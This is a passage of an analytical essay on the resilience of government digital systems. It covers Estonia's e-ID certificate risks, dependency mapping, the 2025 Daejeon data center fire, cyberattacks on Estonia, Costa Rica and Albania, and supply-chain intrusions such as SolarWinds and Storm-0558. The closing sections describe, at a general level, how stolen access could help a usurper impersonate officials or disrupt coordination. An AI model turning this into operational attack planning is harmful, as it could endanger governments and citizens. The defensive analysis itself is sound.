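Defenders of the Estonian design can argue that, despite these powers, the national digital identity has no master key that would let whoever controls it act as anyone. A cardholder's private keys are on her own chip, so an intruder at SK or RIA would find no store of them to steal. Several organizations issue credentials, and a person can dispute a signature in court.

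The point about chips is mostly right, but there have been exceptions. According to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, the manufacturer generated some private keys outside the chip, which would have let whoever generated them use a card without holding it or knowing the PIN. The authorities knew of no misuse. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes a separate manufacturing flaw that in one case allowed a private key to be fully recovered. The bigger problem is that a hostile certificate authority can certify a new key in anyone's name, so it does not need the person's existing key.

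In the summer of 2025, SK still maintained the certificates for the card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Another company, Zetes Estonia, was due to start certifying new cards at the end of that year. A second issuer should limit the damage if one company goes out of service, but it does little against forgery, because a service that trusts both companies will accept a false certificate from either. Both companies also depend on the honesty of RIA, which maintains the national list of trusted providers.

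Courts have good evidence in ordinary disputes. Cybernetica points out that after the 2017 flaw, timestamps could show that someone had signed a document before information about the vulnerability became available. A court would have had much less evidence at DigiNotar, where the intruder had tampered with the records and could have produced certificates that looked identical to real ones. A forged payment order can also take effect within an afternoon, well before a court can rule on it.

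The master key claim therefore overstates what an outsider could do. An outsider would have to take control of a certificate authority, stay undetected and get officials to act on orders that their supposed authors could deny issuing. The claim is closer to the truth about the power of those in office to exclude people. A government that controls the police can suspend its opponents' certificates without forging anything, and the victims would have to rely on judges willing to overrule it and officials who obey the judges.

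## Finding the systems on which everything else depends

In December 2025, a configuration error disrupted three Estonian services at once, exposing a weak point they shared. Dependency mapping is a way to find such points before they fail. Engineers list a government's systems, record what each one needs to work, and look for those whose loss would stop many others.

### From a list to a map

A dependency map shows each system as a node, with an arrow to everything it relies on. A pension application, for example, has arrows to the population register, the identity system and the payment system. Each of these has an arrow to a data center, which in turn has arrows to its power supply and cooling plant. To find out what depends on the cooling plant, an engineer follows the arrows backwards and counts every service she reaches. The count can run into the hundreds even if only one arrow points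 directly at the plant.

The map also has to show where a system has an alternative. If a clerk can log in with either an identity card or Mobile-ID, neither is a single point of failure. If both rely on the same certificate authority, that authority may be one. The basic test is to delete a node from the map and see which services can no longer get everything they need by any route. Engineers can then repeat the test for pairs of nodes, because when two systems back each other up, services fail only if both are lost. A center with 709 systems has about 250,000 such pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Confirming the dependencies shown on the map takes much longer, because someone has to ask the people who run each system.

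### Availability and authority

The deletion test finds systems that are critical for availability, meaning that services stop without them. Others are critical for authority, because whoever controls them can change what other systems do or issue orders that those systems accept as genuine. These include the systems that manage administrator accounts, software updates, payment approval and identity.

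The two rankings can differ greatly. A server that distributes software updates could be down for a week before many people noticed, so it would rank low on the deletion test. But someone who controls it can alter the programs on every machine that installs those updates, which is roughly what intruders did through the American supplier SolarWinds. Losing a cooling plant, by contrast, can stop hundreds of services, but controlling it does not let anyone approve a payment.

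A map of authority therefore needs different arrows, running from each system to the people and systems that can change it or approve its actions. For the pension, they would lead to the population register's administrators, the official who releases the monthly payments, and the company that updates the software. The engineer then asks what someone who controlled each of these could order. The first map would be enough for someone who only wanted to stop the computers, but this one would be more useful to someone trying to govern through them.

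### Chains, copies and shared causes

Suppose a pension payment needs five systems that fail independently, each of which works 99.9% of the time. The chance that all five are working is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. Each system is down for roughly nine hours a year, but the pension service is down for about 44. With twenty systems, it would be down for about a week.

Adding replicas has the opposite effect. If two replicas each fail independently with probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But suppose a tenth of each replica's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as a fire in a room they share. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It contributes 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, to the probability that both fail. The remaining failures add 0.009², which is less than 0.0001, so the total is about 0.001, roughly ten times the independent figure. A third replica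 in the same room would hardly help, because the fire would destroy it too.

The same reasoning applies to capture. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of taking over each of ten registers. If the attempts are independent, the chance of taking all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, while the chance of taking at least one is 97%. This is the best case for a federated design like Estonia's, in which small losses are likely and total loss is very rare. But if all ten registers run the same software, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that opens them all, the chance of total loss rises to about 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. Even if every owner halved the separate risk to their own register, the chance of total loss would still be about 5%. An administrator with rights over all ten registers creates the same problem without any flaw in the software.

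These probabilities are only illustrative, and independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. In South Korea, state auditors worked with friendly hackers to attack seven public systems that hold large amounts of personal data and breached all seven, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hackers breach all tested public-sector systems in Korean audit board's simulated cyberattack*. If each system independently had a 0.3 chance of being breached, all seven would be breached about once in 4,600 tries. Either the systems were individually much weaker than that or they shared weaknesses, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. The auditors showed that they could access data, which is less than controlling what the systems do.

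### The Daejeon fire

South Korea has had an unusually well-documented case of common-cause failure. The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computers at three sites for ministries and local governments. Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* that more than a third of NIRS's roughly 1,600 systems were in Daejeon.

On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers there were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement. The batteries provided backup power for the servers, and NIRS was moving them because a 2022 fire at another data center had shown how dangerous such batteries were. The workers had not fully cut the power to the battery racks. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the state's Board of Audit and Inspection presumes sparks between two racks started the fire.

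By the first count, 647 systems went offline. The fire directly damaged 96 of them. Staff shut down the other 551, about 85% of the total, to protect them from the heat. Those systems shared a building and its cooling with the machines that burned. The order of the repairs shows what the information systems depended on. According to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a reform plan from South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, engineers restored the cooling on the lower floors early on September 28, then the network and security equipment, and could start on the information systems only that evening.

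The systems affected by the data center fire included 436 that served the public and 211 internal ones, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center*. Among them were the Government24 portal, online postal services and the 119 emergency call system. Banks had trouble opening accounts by mobile phone because they relied on the government to verify customers' identity, a dependency that a map of government systems alone would have missed.

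Few of the 647 systems had a working substitute. Asia Economy's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), citing data from the office of Democratic Party lawmaker Yoon Kunyoung, reports that 28 of them (4.3%) had server recovery, in which a second server takes over at once. Another 19 had only a copy of their data from which staff could rebuild the service. None of the 96 systems in the burned room had server recovery.

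The later audit found that 54 of a corrected total of 709 systems had some form of disaster recovery, and staff used only seven of these after the fire, according to 김 in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. The auditors also found that 237 of 690 backup installations were in the same room as the original, and some systems lost both. A single fire in Daejeon could therefore disable about a third of the backups, whereas only a tenth of failures in the worked example had a shared cause.

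NIRS had received warnings, including an equipment fault in November 2023 that affected 189 systems. A dedicated backup center in Gongju, finished in May 2023, was unused because it lacked money and equipment. One agency told the committee's interviewers that it had asked NIRS in March 2024 to provide disaster recovery for a top-grade system. NIRS refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy.

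### Ninety-five days

By the afternoon of September 29, staff had restored 73 systems. The number reached 167 on October 8, according to Asia Economy's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025), and 424 on October 21. Staff restored the last system on December 30, 95 days after the fire. The interior minister said that many systems in the two worst-hit rooms worked together with systems on the floor below, so an undamaged machine could still be unusable.

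The order of repairs made the disruption worse. NIRS had set no target recovery times for its different grades of system, and it worked first on the most damaged rooms. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four.

For two weeks after the fire, the government did not know exactly what it had lost. It corrected the number of affected systems from 647 to 709 on October 9, after staff had restored N-TOPS, the internal management system they needed to confirm the count (Asia Economy, *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). An up-to-date list on paper, or on a laptop in another city, would have prevented this delay.

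About 858 terabytes of data on G-Drive, a shared drive for officials' working documents, were permanently lost because the drive had no backup. The interior ministry said the drive's large, slow storage made external backup difficult. Officials believed that final reports had survived in the separate system for approving documents, but drafts and working files were gone. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work on the drive.

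Reports of how many officials lost files range from 125,000 to 750,000. The highest figure comes from Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, for the news service MLex. It matches the size of the entire national civil service in 2022, as given in Lim's *Reduce Civil Servants by 1% Annually*, so it is probably a headcount mistaken for a number of users. Another figure, 191,000, appears to be the number of officials allotted space on the drive as of August, based on *South Korea* (2025), a blog post reproducing a news report. Asia Economy's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* puts the number of actual users at 125,000. That is the best available estimate of how many people lost files, though no source counts the users who had files on the drive.

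### Inquiries and a new inventory

The police referred 19 people, including the head of NIRS, to prosecutors on suspicion of causing the fire through negligence. On September 7, 2026, the audit board reported that the contractors had illegally subcontracted the battery work to two unlicensed firms. It put the damage at 351.1 billion won including social costs, compared with NIRS's estimate of 59.7 billion.

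The government also changed how it grades the importance of its systems, which it had judged mainly by their number of users. In ZDNet Korea's *배일권 행안부 국장 "재난에도 멈추지 않는 AI 정부"…'DR 생태계' 판 키운다*, an interior ministry official said the old method could rank a blood management system low, because few people use it although lives depend on it. The new grades, A1 to A4, reflect how an outage would affect people's lives. The committee proposed weighing who uses a system and how often, how far the damage would spread, what other systems connect to it, and whether a substitute exists.

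By late August 2026 the ministry had regraded 15,033 public systems and placed 73 in A1, according to Financial News' *Public Information Systems Reclassified* (2026). The number had risen to 76 by October 2, when Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reported the ministry's plans. Each A1 system is to run at two data centers and recover within an hour. Recovery targets are 3 to 12 hours for A2, one to five days for A3 and three weeks for A4. Thirteen core systems, including resident registration, come first, with a deadline in the first half of 2027. The government also plans to close the Daejeon center by 2030.

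Running a system at two sites would have prevented much of the disruption in Daejeon. The ministry told the committee's task force that recovery time approaches zero if the second center is within 50 kilometers of the first. But the closer the centers are, the more likely one earthquake or regional power failure is to hit both. Instant copying also reproduces false entries, so the government still needs older backups. The committee's plan treats backup and disaster recovery as separate duties.

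The plan's preference for private cloud companies deserves more scrutiny. Executives from Naver Cloud, KT Cloud, NHN Cloud and other technology companies sat on the task force that recommended it. According to 김's *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화*, the government chose a consortium led by KT in July 2026 to plan the future of NIRS. These companies may well run safer data centers than the one in Daejeon, but the 2022 fire that prompted the battery move was at a private data center. If many agencies move to the same few companies, those companies become the new shared dependency.

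### What the inventory leaves out

South Korea's new grades measure availability. The committee proposed classifying data separately, by confidentiality and integrity, to decide where the government may store it. Neither scale directly measures what orders someone could issue by controlling a system. An update server or a set of administrator accounts could therefore get a low grade, or no grade at all if nobody lists it as a system.

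People outside the hierarchy, such as contractors, are also easy to leave out. A former NIRS official told the committee that the agency had about 300 civil servants and around 1,000 contractor staff. NIRS ran the infrastructure and the ministries ran the services on top of it, so no one was responsible for the risk to the whole. Divided responsibility can also leave physical hazards unrecorded. The fire service's record of the Daejeon site did not mention the lithium batteries, and a member of parliament said that firefighters learned only 54 minutes after dispatch that the batteries were in the same room as the servers (Asia Economy's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025)).

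A good map of these systems would show a saboteur which room to burn and an intruder whose account to steal. Governments therefore have sound reasons to restrict it, but in Daejeon secrecy also blocked a fire inspection. The fire authorities had decided to inspect the server rooms, including the one that later burned, and an NIRS official refused because the rooms were a security zone. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) places the decision to inspect five months before the fire. The Korean daily 세계일보's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다* dates it to April 2024, which is more likely because 김's account of the audit also puts the refusal in 2024.

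The government can share parts of the map without sharing all of it. The interior minister promised to publish the corrected list of 709 systems, which does not show how the systems connect or who administers them. Firefighters need to know where the batteries are and how to cut the power, but not which accounts can approve payments. The people restoring the systems need a copy of the full map that they can open when the data center is down.

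## Attacks that stopped government services, from Estonia to Costa Rica

The Daejeon fire stopped hundreds of government systems by accident, but hackers have also stopped government services on purpose in several countries, in some cases for months. Those states lost money and a great deal of private data, but the hackers did not get a state to carry out their orders in any of the well-known cases.

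### Estonia, 2007

In late April 2007, Estonia's government began to move a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the center of Tallinn. Riots broke out, and late on April 27 attackers began targeting government and news websites. The attacks lasted 22 days, until May 18. Most were denial-of-service attacks, in which computers send a website so many requests that it cannot answer the genuine ones.

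*International Cyber Incidents* (Tikk, Kaska and Vihul, 2010) divides the attacks into two phases. In the first few days, angry volunteers copied simple commands from Russian-language web forums. From April 30, the attackers also used large botnets (networks of hijacked computers), one of which had about 85,000 machines. At the peak, foreign traffic aimed at government institutions was nearly 400 times its normal level.

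On May 9, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, the attacks shut down up to 58 sites at once. The targets over the three weeks included the president, parliament and every ministry except culture. Hansapank, the largest bank, lost its online service for about an hour and a half on May 9 and two hours on May 10. The second-largest bank was offline for an hour and a half on May 15. Calls to the emergency number 112 were briefly blocked.

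The state's registers kept working. More than 450 public bodies were already using X-Road every day, and Tikk and colleagues found no disruption to vital databases. Flooding a ministry's website required no password and could stop citizens from opening it, but it gave no access to the data behind the site, and entries in the population register were unchanged. One attacker did break into the governing Reform Party's site and posted a false apology in Russian under the name of Prime Minister Andrus Ansip. Because the site belonged to a party, even a convincing forgery would have had no official force.

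Engineers responded by adding capacity and filtering out malicious requests. They also cut incoming traffic from abroad, which left people outside Estonia without some services for longer than people inside it. The Police Board replaced its website with a single plain page.

No bank or agency published its losses. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study from the NATO-accredited research center StratCom COE, puts them "in the billions of Euro" without explaining the estimate. The estimate is hard to believe. Tikk and colleagues cite a figure they could not verify, at least $1 million for a one-hour outage. At that rate, the five hours of bank outages cost about $5 million, and the remaining losses would have to be hundreds of times larger to reach the billions.

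Estonian ministers blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The foreign minister said some of the attacking computers belonged to Russian government agencies, but NATO StratCom COE notes that hackers had probably hijacked those too. A member of Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth group, claimed to have taken part in the attacks. By August 2009 Estonian courts had convicted only one person, a 20-year-old from Tallinn who had attacked the Reform Party's site. This was partly because the law generally let investigators collect communications data only for crimes that carried at least three years in prison, and most computer crimes carried a maximum of one.

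### Costa Rica, 2022

The attackers in Costa Rica got inside the government's systems. On April 18, 2022, the finance ministry reported problems with its computers, and Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal gang, claimed responsibility (Associated Press). Conti used ransomware, a program that locks an organization's files until the organization pays, and reportedly demanded $10 million.

The attack disabled the online tax and customs systems, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn. The finance ministry then switched off other platforms it thought were vulnerable. Reuters' *Cyberattack hits Costa Rica ministry, government has to disable services* (2022) reported that it also suspended payroll services for the education ministry and the electoral court. The finance ministry collects taxes and pays public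 employees, so one break-in affected both state revenue and public wages. Conti tried to get into other government bodies almost every day until May 2, according to a timeline in a WIRED article reprinted by Q Costa Rica.

Imports and exports suffered first. The customs service issued contingency rules for moving goods from port to warehouse, unloading them and clearing them, and the law firm BLP urged companies to keep all their documents. But the Costa Rica manager of the cybersecurity company Soluciones Seguras told WIRED that a manual import form took ten days to appear, and that each import then took a lot of paperwork and many days to process. Costa Rica could still run its customs by hand, but had to work out how during the emergency.

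The customs system reopened on June 24, after about two months, according to EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022). The online tax system followed on June 26 and the ministry's public lookup service on July 12. The tax authority had to decide when the legal deadlines for its procedures would resume, and it allowed for further extensions if the backlog was more than its staff could handle (EY).

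By then a second gang, Hive, had attacked the Costa Rican Social Security Fund. The fund issues sick notes and pays disability and old-age pensions, according to a Costa Rican presentation published by the Council of Europe. It also runs the public health system. In its *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks*, the rating agency Moody's considered the health system severely affected.

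Estimates of the losses conflict. WIRED cites local reports ranging from $38 million a day to $125 million over 48 hours. The exporters' union claimed more than $500 million in one week, according to *Alleged Cyberattack on Costa Rican Treasury and Customs Systems* (2022), a notice from the freight company Expeditors. The union's figure may include goods that were delayed and sold later. The damage to public finances seems to have been smaller. The government temporarily could not collect taxes digitally or track its own spending, but Moody's still expected a deficit close to its earlier forecast of 4.8% of GDP.

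Costa Rica refused to pay. *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, puts the stolen data at 672 gigabytes, almost 97% of which ended up online. The attack came in the last weeks of Carlos Alvarado's presidency, and he said it was meant to threaten the country's stability during the transition. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on May 8 and announced a national emergency at his first government council, according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022).

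In May, Conti talked of overthrowing the government, probably to press for the ransom. The gang could stop the customs system, but it is only known to have locked systems and published files. There is no sign that it decided which containers entered the country or whom the state paid. The transfer of power took place on schedule, and the state of emergency gave extra powers to the president Conti was threatening.

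### Albania, 2022

In May 2022 Albania's government closed its service counters and made an online portal, e-Albania, the only route to most administrative services. Two months later a cyberattack took the portal down. IDM Albania (2023), a policy institute in Tirana, argues that the country had not been ready to close the counters. The government said 95% of its services were online, but that figure excluded services outside central government, and roughly 63% of the services on the portal offered little more than information and downloadable documents.

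The intruders had already been in the network for about 14 months, according to CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), an alert by the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI. They had entered through an unpatched Microsoft SharePoint server. The Council of Europe's *Threats, trends and impact of ransomware attacks in Albania* (2022), an Albanian presentation, adds that a misconfigured administrator account helped the intruders stay. They spent months copying officials' email.

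On July 15 the government's security software detected ransomware spreading through the network. Once the defenders responded, the attackers switched to a wiper, which permanently destroys data. The head of the government's IT agency, AKSHI, thought the ransomware had only been a distraction from the wiper (Albanian Daily News' *e-Albania, 98% of Online Services Restored*). AKSHI then disconnected all government systems to stop the wiper from spreading, and it reached only 10% of them. So most services went down because the state had disconnected them, which was probably the right decision.

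With the counters closed, many people had no other way to apply. The education ministry had to pause online registration, according to the news site Exit. Online tax filing kept working because it ran on servers that the attackers had not targeted (Security Affairs' *A massive cyberattack hit Albania*). After almost four weeks, the Albanian government announced that 1,214 of the portal's 1,225 services were available again. AKSHI said no data had been deleted, which may mean that it used backups to restore whatever the wiper had destroyed.

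The attackers returned on September 9 and hit the police system that records who enters and leaves the country. According to the Albanian presentation published by the Council of Europe, border officers saw a message on their screens that threatened the country with more suffering for supporting the MEK, an Iranian opposition group with about 3,000 members in Albania. The police shut the system down for a few days, and queues formed at the border. The message was a taunt and contained no instructions for the officers.

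Microsoft and the FBI attributed the July attack to Iran, which denied it. Before Microsoft's attribution, one Albanian security expert had guessed that the main causes were Albania's NATO membership and its progress toward joining the EU (Global Voices' *Repeated cyberattacks across the Western Balkans highlight need for an organized approach* (2022)). Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on September 7, becoming the first country known to do so over a cyberattack. It also considered invoking NATO's collective defense clause but decided against it, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*.

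Prime Minister Edi Rama called the damage serious but minimal compared with what the attackers had wanted. He had an interest in saying so, but the portal's restoration supports his claim about public services. The stolen data was a lasting loss. The attackers published police and government files and ran online polls to let followers choose what to release next.

AKSHI denied responsibility. It argued that the government had bought the vulnerable system with EU money without involving the agency, and that AKSHI had only hosted the servers. IDM Albania found this odd, since the agency's legal duties include securing government systems. In late 2022 prosecutors investigated several IT staff for possible misconduct.

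### From Montenegro to the 2025 floods

Two smaller states also lost government services later in 2022. In Montenegro, ransomware took government websites and services offline in August. Officials first blamed Russia, but a criminal gang called Cuba later claimed the attack. In Vanuatu, government email and websites went down in November, just as a new government was taking office, and officials spent weeks working with paper and private email accounts.

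In January 2025, an attack disabled Slovakia's land registry, a base register, and property transfers stalled until the state restored it from backups. A flood of traffic like the one Estonia suffered in 2007 could have blocked the registry's website, but officials would still have been able to use the registry itself.

Estonia has become much better at handling floods of malicious traffic. In August 2022 it faced its largest since 2007, and Logan Carmichael, a researcher at the University of Tartu writing in Postimees, reports only minor disruption. In 2025 hackers of Algerian origin attacked public and private websites in Estonia in three waves, apparently because Estonia supports Israel. ERR News' *Pro-Palestine hackers launched cyberattacks on Estonia in 2025* reports that they sent more than 500 million malicious requests in three hours, an average of about 46,000 a second, and disrupted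 20 sites. That May, hackers of Moroccan origin attacked the websites of Estonia's security authorities ten times and sent 225 million requests in under 40 minutes.

RIA's deputy director general told a parliamentary committee that the new attackers used different tools from the Russian ones, so his staff had to develop countermeasures during the attacks and do much of the defensive work by hand. He was also worried that the two groups of hackers were cooperating. Like the attacks of 2007, these made websites hard to reach but gave the attackers no control over what the state did.

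### Why some outages last longer

The floods of traffic that hit Estonia caused outages of hours, while the break-ins in Costa Rica and Albania caused outages of weeks or months. A website works again once a flood ends, but after a break-in, staff have to make sure the intruder is gone before they can safely reconnect anything, including systems the intruder may never have touched. Albania disconnected everything although the wiper had reached only a tenth of its systems, much as staff in Daejeon shut down hundreds of machines that the fire had not damaged. A state that can isolate one agency without cutting off the rest should recover faster. Albania's tax filing ran on separate servers and survived, which is a small piece of evidence for this.

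Estonia has suffered nothing as serious as the Albanian attack, and IDM Albania argues, roughly, that this shows Estonia's more advanced system is also tougher. This is weak evidence for Estonia's defenses, because the best-known attacks on Estonia were floods of traffic from outside, while the intruders in Albania had been inside its systems for over a year. How well Estonia would recover from a wiper in its central systems remains unknown. IDM Albania also points out that Estonia has kept in-person channels for services such as vehicle registration, and its advice to keep such channels is sound.

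A bigger problem with drawing conclusions from these cases is how they became public. According to Carmichael, no government had publicly acknowledged a cyberattack on its country before Estonia did so in 2007. Costa Rica's president did not require government bodies to report security incidents until the Conti attack was under way (The Record's *Conti ransomware attack was aimed at destabilizing government transition* (2022)). Governments have surely kept other failures to themselves. Successes also go unreported, since an agency that stops an intruder on the first day or restores a server overnight has little reason to announce it.

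Conti wanted a ransom and the attackers in Albania wanted publicity, so both had reason to make themselves known. Someone who wanted to change land titles or approve false payments would instead try to stay hidden and keep every service running. Albania's intruders read officials' email for months, and the public might never have learned of it if they had not then destroyed data. The known cases are therefore good evidence that stopping services does not by itself let an attacker direct the government, but much weaker evidence that no attacker has quietly directed part of one.

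## Software suppliers as a way into many agencies

The intruders in Albania got in through an unpatched government server. In a supply-chain compromise, an intruder goes through a supplier instead and can reach every organization that trusts its products. Estonia's federated design gives little protection against this, because agencies with separate databases may still install the same program.

### How one supplier reaches many agencies

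Suppose the police and the tax authority exchange data only through X-Road, but both monitor their networks with the same commercial program, which needs wide access to those networks. Both agencies install its updates because the maker's digital signature is valid and because skipping updates would leave known flaws unfixed. An intruder who alters an update inside the maker's systems soon has his own code running in both agencies. He does not need X-Road to get from one to the other, and a register's access rules do little to stop someone who is already inside the register's network.

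A cloud provider can expose many agencies to attack without sending them any software. It stores their email on its own machines and verifies users' identities when they log in, so a flaw in that check affects every customer.

X-Road members' security servers run shared software developed by NIIS. A malicious version could in principle sign requests in the name of any member that installed it. This is an inference from the design, not a reported attack.

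### SolarWinds

The best-known case involved SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many US agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019. From February 2020 they put malicious code into a file that SolarWinds then included in several Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

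SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update, but that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100. A White House official quoted by HSToday counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. On either count, the intruders exploited less than 1% of the organizations they could have reached. The agencies' defenses probably did little to keep the number low. The malicious code sent back information about each network, which the intruders used to pick the customers with the most valuable intelligence. Every further break-in would have taken skilled people's time and increased the risk of discovery.

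A private security company, FireEye, discovered the intruders, not the government. It detected them in its own systems in November 2020, about eight months after the first altered updates and 22 months after the break-in at SolarWinds. In December CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion or turn it off, so they lost a tool they had used to monitor their networks.

In January 2021 the Department of Justice said the intruders had potentially accessed around 3% of its mailboxes, with no sign that they had reached classified systems. In a fuller statement, it listed 27 US attorneys' offices with compromised email accounts. In the four New York offices, the intruders had accessed the accounts of at least 80% of employees. The department assumed that they had all the email in the compromised accounts from about May 7 to December 27, 2020. A small share of a department's mailboxes can therefore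 include those of most staff who prosecute federal crimes in New York, and their email may well discuss informants and sealed cases.

The count of nine agencies is uncertain. SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reports that only nine agencies, not necessarily the same ones, could say with confidence whether they had found such activity. GAO found that some agencies had preserved more evidence than others, and warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access. Many of the private victims were technology companies, and CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised* reports that the intruders concentrated on those whose products could be used for further break-ins.

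### A stolen key at Microsoft

In 2023 another group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China, got into government email through Microsoft's cloud. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a piece of signed data that lets them open their mailbox without entering their password again. Anyone with a key for signing tokens can make them for other people's accounts, and Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys.

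The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the key, combined with a second flaw, could open essentially any account on Microsoft's online email service for organizations. Microsoft had created the key in 2016, for consumer accounts only, and had meant to retire it in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. Microsoft avoided another such outage, but the key still worked seven years after it was created.

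The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

The State Department discovered the intrusion on June 15, 2023, through an alert its staff had built using a log that Microsoft included only in a premium license. British victims did not have that log. Microsoft's initial advice led British investigators to spend two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which proved irrelevant. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24.

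The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. By the end of the review, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, which it soon realized was inaccurate but did not correct until March 2024. Governments had few ways to check for themselves, since only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a Board member, credited the company with significant efforts to improve since then.

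### SharePoint and Singapore's telecom operators

In July 2025, running SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, on an organization's own servers was riskier than using Microsoft's cloud version, though the 2023 theft might have led a government to prefer its own servers. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in servers that organizations ran themselves. The flaw, a variant of one Microsoft had patched earlier that month, did not affect the cloud version.

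CPO Magazine names a US nuclear agency, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Education, Florida's revenue department, and governments in Europe and the Middle East among the victims. It cites a count by the Dutch company Eye Security of more than 400 compromised servers and 148 organizations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 9,717 self-hosted servers were exposed to the internet, but many of these may have been safe. In a separate count that week, only 424 internet addresses were confirmed as vulnerable.

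US officials would not say how badly the attacks had affected the federal government, according to CyberScoop. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the breach at the nuclear agency had not exposed classified information. CISA (2025) analyzed malicious files from the attacks, including one that steals cryptographic keys. An intruder who has a server's keys may be able to get back in after its administrator installs the patch.

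The two Microsoft cases illustrate a trade-off. In 2023, Microsoft could shut the intruders out of every customer's mailbox by invalidating one key. In 2025, each organization had to repair its own SharePoint servers, but the attackers also had to break into those servers separately because no single key opened them all.

Singapore has four major telecom suppliers, M1, Simba, Singtel and StarHub, and intruders attacked all of them. On July 18, 2025, a minister disclosed that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. The government did not name the four companies as targets until February 2026, in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *China-linked APT UNC3886 targets Singapore telcos*, describes the group as linked to China.

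The operators detected the group and alerted the government, and more than 100 government defenders then worked with the operators for over eleven months. The intruders took a small amount of technical data, probably about the networks themselves. They once gained limited access to critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services. The agency found no evidence that they had taken customer records.

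RH-ISAC's *Singapore Government Reports Technical Details of Telecom Targeting* links UNC3886 to earlier compromises of widely used equipment and software from Juniper, Fortinet and VMware. A flaw in a product the four telecom operators shared could have helped the group break into them. But the Singapore agency's account does not name the products involved, so the group may instead have been persistent enough to break in four separate times.

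### What a usurper could do with this access

A would-be usurper could learn from stolen email which officers and judges were likely to resist him and whom he could blackmail. In Singh's account of coups, success depends on what each unit expects the others to do, so reading their private messages beforehand would help. Email would also reveal procedures, such as which official releases the monthly pension payments and who covers for her when she is away.

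Intruders could also use this kind of access for sabotage. GAO judged that the SolarWinds intruders could have carried out "far more destructive operations" than spying. Coup plotters who disabled several ministries' email on the day of the coup might keep their opponents from coordinating for some hours, though they would still need people to obey them.

An attacker with full access to a minister's mailbox could send instructions from her real address, and a subordinate might well follow them. A formal order in Estonia would be harder to fake, because a forged email login would not give him the minister's signing key. She could also disown the message, so impersonation would work best for informal instructions that take effect quickly and are hard to undo.

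Nobody has publicly shown that the intruders in any of these four cases got a government to carry out an order, changed an official decision or redirected public money. This is only modestly reassuring, because the SolarWinds intruders and Storm-0558 were collecting intelligence, and issuing false orders would have risked exposing a valuable source. Still, a foreign service has no police or judges in the country to enforce its forged instructions. A domestic usurper might have both, but if he were already in office, he could probably achieve more by ordering a supplier or an administrator to help him than by breaking into their systems.

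### Checking the software and limiting its rights

Checking the signature on an update stops an outsider from distributing a fake one, but it would not have exposed the altered Orion updates, because SolarWinds released them itself. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said the intruders had got into the build process, which turns programmers' code into a finished product (Washington Times, 2021).

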